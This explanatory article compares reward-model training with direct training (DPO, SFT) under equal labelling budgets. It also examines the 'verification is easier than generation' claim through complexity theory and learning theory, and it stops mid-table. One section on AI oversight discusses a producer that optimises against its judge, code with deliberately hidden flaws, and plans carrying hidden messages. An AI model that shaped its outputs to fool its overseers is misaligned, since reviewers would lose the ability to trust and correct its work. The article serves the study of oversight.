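# Is checking easier than producing? Reward models and direct training under equal labelling budgets

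## What is being compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgement. A model that has already learned to predict text writes several outputs for the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, then train the first model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. A common argument for using a reward model is that judging an output is easier than producing one, summarised in the slogan "verification is easier than generation". Simpler methods skip the reward model and train the first model directly on whatever the annotators supply. A fair comparison gives both approaches the same labels or the same labelling budget.

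An annotator with ten hours and a pile of Reddit posts that need short summaries can write the summaries herself, or she can read two machine-written summaries of each post and pick the better one. If writing takes ten minutes and choosing takes two (the figures are invented), she can produce 60 demonstrations or 300 comparisons in that time. A demonstration is an output written as an example of what the model should produce, and a comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI's models on this task.

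### What each kind of label trains

Demonstrations train the generator, the model that writes the outputs. (In reinforcement learning the usual word is "policy".) A generator $\pi_\theta$ writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt $x$ and the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the annotator's own tokens become as probable as possible:

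$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is behaviour cloning, which Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* as the most basic form of imitation learning. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the formula does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also trains the generator to imitate the poor demonstrations along with the good ones.

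Comparisons need other treatment, since the better of two machine summaries may still be a bad summary. In two-stage training the developer first fits a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, which gives each output a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

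If summary A scores 1.5 and summary B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$ that the annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

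Fitting the reward model means minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the output the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, so a surprising choice moves the parameters more. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a copy of the SFT model, with one added layer that outputs the score.

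The second stage optimises the generator against those scores. With reinforcement learning, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this term, the generator can drift towards outputs unlike any that the annotators compared, for which a high score may be little evidence of quality. Best-of-n is a cruder method that draws $n$ outputs from the generator, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It changes no parameters, but it has to generate $n$ outputs each time one is needed. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement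 learning to be similar in quality when both methods had reached the same average reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best generator is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

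Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, there to make the probabilities add up to one, and far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Two outputs to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of their rewards, the intractable term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, which depends only on the generator and the reference model:

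$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO puts this quantity where the reward model's score stood in the earlier loss, and so gets a loss on the generator itself:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose training has multiplied the chosen summary's probability by 2.7, relative to the reference model, and divided the rejected summary's by 2.7. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. Their difference is 1, so the generator, used as a reward model, again predicts a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the chosen summary.

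The 300 comparisons can train a reward model, or they can train the generator directly through DPO. "Direct training" covers both DPO on comparisons and SFT on demonstrations. Comparing DPO with two-stage training isolates the effect of the method, because both use the same labels. SFT uses different labels as well as a different method, so comparing it with two-stage training can't separate the two effects.

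### Four claims under one slogan

People who say that verification is easier than generation may mean any of these:

- **(a)** Checking a solution takes less computation than finding one.
- **(b)** People judge outputs more cheaply, or more reliably, than they produce them.
- **(c)** A model needs fewer labels to learn to judge outputs than to learn to produce them.
- **(d)** From the same labels, two-stage training yields a better generator than direct training.

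Each of them claims a generation-verification gap, but the gaps are in different things: computing steps, human effort or accuracy, the number of labels, and the quality of the final model.

The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) illustrates the computational claim (a) with factoring. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether such gaps are real for a very large class of problems. Checking is not always easier. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

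Claim (b), about humans, can fail even where (a) holds. With a good set of test cases, a computer can check a short program almost at once. But an annotator who has only the program's text must follow someone else's reasoning line by line, and Wei observes that for some programs this takes as long as writing them.

Even when an annotator can check summaries easily, learning her check from her labels may be no easier for a model than learning to write. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) discusses such a case. Suppose the quality of a summary is its ROUGE-L score, which roughly counts how many of its words appear, in order, in a reference summary that a person wrote. An annotator who has the reference can rank two summaries in moments, so (b) is true. But a reward model sees only the post and the candidate summary. To predict her ranking exactly, it would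 have to contain the reference summaries, and a model that contained them could simply output them. Claim (c) fails because the annotator relied on references that the reward model has to learn from scratch.

Swamy and colleagues also describe a case where (c) should hold. To learn which routes through a maze are good, a model needs examples of routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, each labelled as preferred to anything else. Learning to walk the maze from labels alone is much more demanding, because the labels must determine the best direction in every cell.

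The maze also shows why (d) does not follow. If there are enough comparisons to settle every cell, direct training also finds the way out, and the reward model adds nothing. The reward model may also predict choices well enough and still be a poor target for optimisation. When Christiano and colleagues fitted one for the video game Pong using only comparisons from the start of training, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

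Wei's "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The law is slightly tangential to this comparison because it fits best where the verifier needs no labelling, as with the rules of Sudoku. A reward model for summaries has to be trained on labels that the annotator makes in the ten hours.

### How the slogan entered alignment research

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. In their best-known example, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, made in under an hour. Writing a reward function for a backflip is hard, and so is controlling a robot's joints by hand, but nearly anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. The example supports (b) for backflips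 but leaves (c) and (d) open, because the team had no backflip demonstrations to train on.

The following year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the idea an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They allowed that "easier" could refer to labour, effort, the number of insights required, or something like computational complexity. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, which have only two possible answers, so judging an answer is no easier than giving it unless the user also wants an explanation. From this assumption, they inferred that teaching a reward function is easier than performing the task. That does not follow from (b) alone, because what a person can judge easily may still take many labels to teach.

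In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike, by then at OpenAI, called the assumption "a very general principle". His evidence includes P versus NP, spectator sports, smartphone reviews and academic peer review, where he compares about 12 hours of reviewing with more than 1,000 hours of writing. Nearly all of it bears on (a) or (b). He grants that producing is sometimes easier than checking, since it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. He also warns that outputs built to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. Leike later repeated the principle in an interview with 80,000 Hours, for "a lot of tasks that we care about, including alignment research".

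Interest in this question comes from a problem that Leike graphs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI improves, it can attempt harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. A model might write an entire code base with subtle bugs that no reviewer would find unaided. Leike proposes having a second model point out possible bugs, reasoning that it is easier to confirm a bug than to find one.

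People who cannot do a task cannot write demonstrations of it, so their judgement is the main thing they can offer. This argument for oversight depends on (b), possibly with machine help for the judge. It does not need (d), because comparisons can train a generator either through DPO or through a reward model. How much a generator can learn from a limited supply of careful judgements depends on (c) and (d), and such judgements are likely to be slow and expensive for tasks at the edge of human ability.

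### Labels, hours and money

A labelling budget is the human annotation available for training. It can be measured in labels, hours or money, and the choice of unit can change the result. For example, Christiano and colleagues report a budget of about 5,000 comparisons of video clips, which took roughly 5 hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

Counting labels makes sense when both routes use the same kind, as DPO and a reward model do. It works poorly when one route uses demonstrations and the other uses comparisons, because a choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information and a forty-token summary carries far more. The two kinds also take different amounts of time to produce. In the opening example, ten hours of work yields either 60 demonstrations or 300 comparisons, so a budget of 60 labels each would give the comparisons only two hours.

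Equal hours can cost different amounts when writing answers and judging them require different people. If only a physician can write a good answer to a medical question but a nurse can judge one, an hour of writing will cost more than an hour of judging. Stiennon and colleagues paid their labellers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished, so in their study hours and money are nearly equivalent measures. Neither measure includes the cost of computing, which can be large for two-stage training. Reinforcement learning on Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a single graphics processor running for a day.

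"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The SFT model learned from summaries that Reddit users had posted with their own texts, which required no paid labelling. The feedback model began with the same kind of training but also used 64,832 human comparisons, part of a collection effort that took thousands of labeller hours. The researchers wrote that a fair comparison would have spent similar labeller time on high-quality demonstrations, but they left it out because it was prohibitively expensive. Because the labelling budgets were unequal, the 18-point lead reflects both the training method and the extra paid labelling.

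## What complexity theory says about checking and finding

Claim (a), that checking a solution takes less computation than finding one, belongs to complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a map of cities and roads has a tour that visits every city exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed tour of 100 cities takes about 100 look-ups, one for each road, and a pass through the list to see that no city is missing or repeated. Finding a tour can take far longer. With 20 cities there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible round trips, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need almost two years to try them all. Better methods skip most of these trips, but on the worst maps the running time of every known method still grows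 exponentially with the number of cities.

### P, NP and certificates

The formal theory deals in yes-no questions. P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For a map that has a tour, the tour itself is the certificate. In symbols, a problem $L$ is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checker $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that

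$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w) = 1$$

Here $x$ is the map and $w$ the proposed tour. The definition requires no evidence when the answer is "no". If a map has no tour, failed attempts to find one don't prove it, and nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that always would.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can solve the problem itself and ignore the certificate. P ≠ NP means that some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore show that no polynomial-time algorithm can correctly tell whether an arbitrary map has a tour. The same would go for finding a tour. A fast yes-no algorithm could also be used to find a tour, by deleting roads one at a time and restoring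 any road whose removal changed the answer to "no", until only the tour was left.

Such a proof would not establish how large the gap is. An algorithm that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps is slower than any polynomial, yet at a billion steps a second it would finish 100 cities in about five and a half hours. The proof would also apply only to the hardest maps. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if programs solved every case people care about, and that P = NP could hold through an algorithm too slow to use. The first possibility is already partly true in practice. His post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, because good tools now solve or approximate many practical instances.

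### The believed gap shrinks

P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote about it on 3 December 2026. He believes that P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime. In November, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists had seen it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not carry over to P ≠ NP because circuits restricted to those two operations may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

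News from a month earlier had counted against the claim that checking is easier than finding. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula such as "(a or not b or c) and (not a or b or d)". Each clause has three terms. Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the formula, but $n$ variables allow $2^n$ choices. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps. The hypothesis had looked likely to be true. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, thought a conjecture of this kind reasonable because the best algorithms barely improved on brute force after more than fifty years of effort.

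OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent still grows with $n$, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, which ETH ruled out. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second such algorithm. An internal model found its core on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

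The saving appears only on very large inputs. If the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, the exponent would be about $0.97n$ for a million variables and $0.66n$ for $2^{100}$ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use.

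So the worst-case gap for 3-SAT is smaller than the hypothesis claimed, though it may still be enormous. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't refute P ≠ NP. It also doesn't lead to a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The best algorithms for that problem take roughly $2^n$ steps, or 40 trillion years for 100 cities at a billion steps a second. According to Computational Complexity, translating such a problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the new result to help. A simple translation uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a place in the tour, so 100 cities need 10,000 variables, and a modest saving on that many variables isn't enough. Many other hardness results assumed ETH, so the arguments for them no longer work, though the results may still be true.

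Leike listed P versus NP among his evidence that evaluation is easier than generation. Most theorists think P ≠ NP is probably true, but it is unproven, and the size of the gap between checking and finding is unknown. The best-known guess at that size has just turned out to be wrong.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth grants that P ≠ NP but denies that this makes verification easier than generation in general. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he observes that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore show only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". He is arguing against a general view about delegating work, which he attributes to Paul Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*.

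His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Producing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but no algorithm can judge correctly, for every program, whether it halts. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applied the algorithm to its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

A commenter offers a less extreme example, the semiprime, which is the product of two primes. Someone can produce one by multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A checker given only 8,633 must in effect factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime, and factoring becomes infeasible for numbers of a thousand digits. This reverses the usual factoring example, in which checking is the easy step.

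Both examples work because many answers are correct and the producer can choose a kind she understands, while the judge must assess any answer submitted. With Hamiltonian cycles, the producer lacks this freedom because someone else has fixed the map. Another commenter objects that Wentworth has therefore switched tasks, from finding a solution to a given problem to finding a problem that has a given solution. This is right about NP, but much of what people ask of language models does leave the producer this freedom. For example, a secure web server can be designed in countless ways, and a careful programmer can write a simple one that she knows is safe, while a reviewer may have to check a tangled one.

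### Sending it back, or asking for a proof

Several replies in the thread argue that a judge doesn't have to decide every case. One compares the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject a baffling one and ask for another. A judge who accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls will never accept one that runs forever, but will also reject many good programs. Rejecting doubtful cases is sensible for a customer, but an annotator who must pick one of two outputs can't reject both.

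Another reply is that the producer should supply a proof along with the answer. A checker given the number 8,633 and the factors 89 and 97 only has to multiply the factors and confirm that each is prime. A program can likewise come with an argument that it halts, and the judge can send back any argument that is too hard to follow. The checker then always receives a certificate, as in NP. The producer also has more work to do, because she must find an answer that she can prove correct.

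One commenter argues that checking an answer to a fixed yes-no question is never harder than finding one, provided the judge may choose what counts as a proof, because the judge can run the producer's own method and see what it returns. The argument is sound, but it applies only to questions with a single right answer. An annotator can't check someone else's summary of a post just by writing her own, since the two may differ and both be good.

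### Finding a flaw and ruling out flaws

The reply most relevant to AI oversight is that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. An expert may take weeks to find a security hole in a large program, but someone with a correct report of the hole knows where to look and can check it by trying the attack. Leike relies on this when he proposes that a second model should point out bugs to the human reviewer. In complexity theory terms, whether a program has a flaw resembles an NP question, with the flaw as its certificate.

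The claim that a program has no flaw is different, and it is usually the one a buyer needs. Like the claim that a map has no tour, it covers every possibility, so no single observation can prove it. One commenter objects that a loop in which an AI reports a problem, people fix it and the AI looks again never gives anyone reason to trust a report that all is well. Another argues, as an example, that showing someone a plan does little to establish that it contains no hidden message.

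When a critic finds no flaw in a program, that is evidence that the program has none, and how strong the evidence is depends on the critic. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all programs contain a flaw and the critic finds 90% of the flaws. If the critic checks a program and finds nothing, the chance that it has a flaw drops from 50% to about 9%. This calculation assumes that the critic's success rate holds for the program at hand, an assumption that fails if whoever wrote the program was looking for flaws that this critic misses.

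The main rejoinder to all these replies is that "try again" works against a clumsy producer, but a producer that optimises against the judge will look for outputs that seem obviously fine, which the judge will have no reason to send back. The rejoinder also holds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers needn't catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. The response was that nobody would write papers on those terms either, and that a meaningful chance of detection is enough for delegating work to AI.

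How often hidden flaws resist explanation is partly an empirical question. One participant objected that a lack of known examples proves little, because nobody could list a flaw too subtle to confirm. Another replied that in software, an attacker can confirm a flaw by breaking in. This second participant had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The break-in argument is weaker for advice whose effects take years to appear.

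### Picking the better of two

The judge in these arguments examines one output and accepts or rejects it. Annotators who compare outputs do a different task, which can be easier or harder. In the travelling salesman problem, anyone can compare two tours of the same cities by adding up the distances, but it is hard to judge whether one tour is the shortest possible. That is a claim about all the other tours, and no short certificate for it is known. With Hamiltonian cycles, comparing can be harder than judging one output. Each proposed tour is plainly valid or invalid, but if one skips a city and the other uses a road that doesn't exist, the rules do not determine which is better.

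Comparing two programs also reduces the need to rule out flaws. If exactly one of them has a flaw, a person who finds it can choose correctly without proving anything about the other program. If she finds none, she has to guess and will be right half the time. Because guessing alone gives a judge 50% accuracy on pairs, comparing that accuracy directly with the share of problems a producer solves makes little sense.

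Comparisons do not set a standard for what is good enough. Only the differences between the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons are meaningful, so no particular score marks the point where outputs become acceptable. Best-of-$n$ selection with such a model returns the highest-scoring output even when all $n$ are wrong.

### What a checkable proof costs

Asking for a proof works best where a machine can check it. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof is roughly 15,000 pages long, spread across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel,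 the small core program that accepts or rejects each step, then checked all of it.

Checking even one paper can be slow for a human reader. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a student he spent many hours confirming every step of one handwritten proof, but then couldn't explain its main idea. He gave up on some famous results. Translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean replaces this labour with a mechanical check, and it caught things that readers had missed. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. For one of these, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a published argument for a major step had a problem, so they proved the step another way.

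The formal proof was much longer than the printed one. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Axiom's figures come to about 2,900 lines of Lean per printed page, so at 45 lines to a page the factor is above 60. Running the check can also take a lot of memory and computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

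People still have to check the formal statement, because a successful proof check is meaningful only if the statement corresponds to what its readers take it to mean, according to the Lean reference manual. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In mid-November, the blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works.

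This trade-off is worthwhile when the judge has little time and the producer has plenty, as with AI agents that work around the clock. It requires an exact statement of what the output should achieve, which exists for some programs but not for a summary of a Reddit post. *The Verification Horizon* argues that even for code, every verifier people can build is only a proxy for what they intend.

### Steps and labels

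Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes complexity theory as the study of "the resources (such as time, space, and randomness)" needed to solve computational problems. Labels are not among those resources in the results above. The checker $V$ in the definition of NP is a known procedure, and the theory measures how many steps it takes. A reward model has to learn its procedure from labelled examples, and the number it needs can be large even when the procedure takes few steps, or the reverse.

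A password is an example of the first case. Checking a guess at a 40-bit password takes 40 single-bit comparisons. But a learner that sees only whether each of its guesses is right may need about a trillion labels before it can tell the password from other strings. A single demonstration would teach it both to check and to produce the password.

By contrast, finding a Hamiltonian cycle is believed to take far more computation than checking one, but it takes no more labels. A learner that knows what counts as a valid tour can try every round trip on the map until one passes, though the search might take longer than the age of the universe.

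Learning would still require labels even if P = NP. In a 2009 passage quoted in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem* (cplxphil, 2009), Fortnow writes that learning would become easy in that case because a computer could find the smallest program consistent with the data. But the data would still have to single out the right program. If every tour that an annotator accepted happened to start in a northern city, her labels would fit both "a valid tour" and "a valid tour that starts in the north", and a faster computer could not determine which she meant.

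## How many examples it takes to learn to check and to learn to produce

Learning theory counts the examples a learner needs, so it is a natural way to test claim (c), that learning to judge outputs takes fewer labels than learning to produce them. The intuition is older than language models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to work out a reward function by watching someone behave well, and called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, the rules of chess, including checkmate, fit on a few pages, but nobody could explain how to play well in that space. If shorter things take fewer examples to learn, learning what counts as winning should take fewer examples than learning how to win.

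Perfect chess can be described by adding one sentence to the rules, "play the move that an exhaustive search shows to be best", although no computer could carry it out. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that any set of candidate value functions, or of models of the environment and its rewards, can be converted into an equally large set of policies by taking the best action under each candidate. The converse does not hold, because a good policy can be simple when the quantities behind it are complicated. "Rest and drink fluids" may be the best advice for every patient with a cold, even if it is hard to predict how each patient would fare under each treatment. So being short to describe gives the reward function an advantage mainly when the generator has no time to search.

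Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Demonstrations alone therefore may not be enough to identify the reward function, even if it is short.

### Counting the candidates

The standard bound for a finite class turns "short" into a number of examples. Suppose a learner has a list $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is always right, and picks any candidate that fits all $n$ of its training examples. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that any such bad candidate survives is then at most $|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

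$$n \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose describing a verifier for some task takes 20 bits and describing a generator takes 200, so there are $2^{20}$ candidate verifiers and $2^{200}$ candidate generators. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the bound gives the number of examples needed for a 95% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 95% of the time. This is $(13.9 + 3.0)/0.05 \approx 340$ for the verifier and $(138.6 + 3.0)/0.05 \approx 2{,}830$ for the generator. Each extra bit of description adds about 14 examples. If a judgement takes two minutes and a demonstration takes ten, labelling takes about 11 hours for the verifier and 472 hours for the generator.

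These numbers of examples are sufficient, but they may not be necessary. A yes-or-no judgement gives at most one bit, so reliably singling out one of $2^{20}$ verifiers takes at least about 20 judgements. In a favourable case, one long demonstration would be enough to single out the generator. The true requirements could therefore be closer together than 340 and 2,830, or their order could even be reversed.

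### When the checker and the producer are the same network

A more serious objection is that developers don't choose from a smaller class of functions when they train a verifier. A reward model is usually a copy of the generator with a different last layer, so the two have almost the same number of parameters. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, suggest reading the logarithm of the class size as a parameter count. A network with $N$ 32-bit parameters can represent at most $2^{32N}$ different functions, so for a billion parameters the bound is about 440 billion examples, whether the network is learning to check or to produce. Stiennon and colleagues trained a useful reward model on 64,832 comparisons, so the bound is far too loose to explain what happens in practice.

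Any advantage for the verifier must come from a bias in training towards some functions over others. A refined version of the bound accounts for this bias by giving each candidate $h$ a weight $p(h)$, fixed before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to at most one. It replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/p(h))$ for the candidate that the learner picks. If training favours functions with short descriptions, a 20-bit verifier might have a weight of $2^{-20}$, and 340 examples are enough again, however many parameters the network has. Claim (c) then depends on whether training favours the right verifier more strongly than the right generator. That is an empirical question, and pretraining complicates it because a model that has read many good summaries starts out better at both tasks.

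A network that both checks and produces outputs can learn to check without learning to produce well, so having the harder job too need not slow its learning to check. This is true even in DPO, where the generator's own log-probabilities serve as the reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward model can score every correct output above every incorrect one by a margin $m$ while the generator's total probability of a correct output grows by a factor of at most $e^{m/\beta}$. With $m = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.4, so a generator that used to succeed once in a million attempts might still succeed only about seven times in a million.

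Razin and colleagues also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on pairs of vertex orderings in which one ordering was a valid cycle. On new graphs, the explicit reward model picked the valid cycle 98.0% of the time and the implicit one 99.3%, but the implicit model never produced a valid cycle when used as a generator. On ordinary text, implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones, which Razin and colleagues attribute to a heavier reliance on the particular tokens in an output. Both kinds of model use the same network and data, so this gap reflects a difference in bias that the parameter count doesn't measure.

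### Many right answers

The figure of 2,830 demonstrations also depends on each prompt having one right output. If a prompt has several, a candidate generator whose output differs from the demonstration may still be correct, so the learner can't discard it. Joshi and colleagues compare two assumptions for this case. One is that the demonstrator's way of choosing answers belongs to a small class. The other, weaker assumption is that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a small class.

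The assumption about the rule is much weaker. Suppose there are 100 prompts with ten correct answers each. For each prompt, a demonstrator might choose evenly among any non-empty subset of the ten. A single rule of correctness therefore allows 1,023 possible demonstrators for one prompt and about $10^{301}$ for all 100. Supervised fine-tuning tries to reproduce the demonstrator's choices, and Joshi and colleagues prove that maximising likelihood in this way can fail to learn when only the class of rules is assumed to be small.

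Their own learner avoids this problem. If all the demonstrations are correct, the number it needs is proportional to $\ln|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of candidate reward functions, regardless of how many correct answers each prompt has. If the demonstrations are imperfect, that number can rise towards $\ln|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$.

A simple standard of correctness can make producing, as well as checking, easy to learn. This weakens claim (c) considerably, because a learner that doesn't have to copy the demonstrator can get from demonstrations the same reduction in examples that people credit to verifiers. Verifiers still have an advantage over SFT in particular. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) restates a related result from Setlur and colleagues, that the shortfall in reward shrinks like $1/n$ with a verifier but only like $1/\sqrt{n}$ when a generator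 imitates varied experts.

### Which verifiers are easy to learn

How many examples a verifier needs also depends on what it has to do. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study verifiers for solutions written out in steps, and prove bounds for several goals. For a class of $2^{20}$ candidates, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, their results come to the following:

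| What the verifier must do | What the annotator supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first faulty step in solutions like those in the training data | Solutions, with the first faulty step marked | About 340 are enough |
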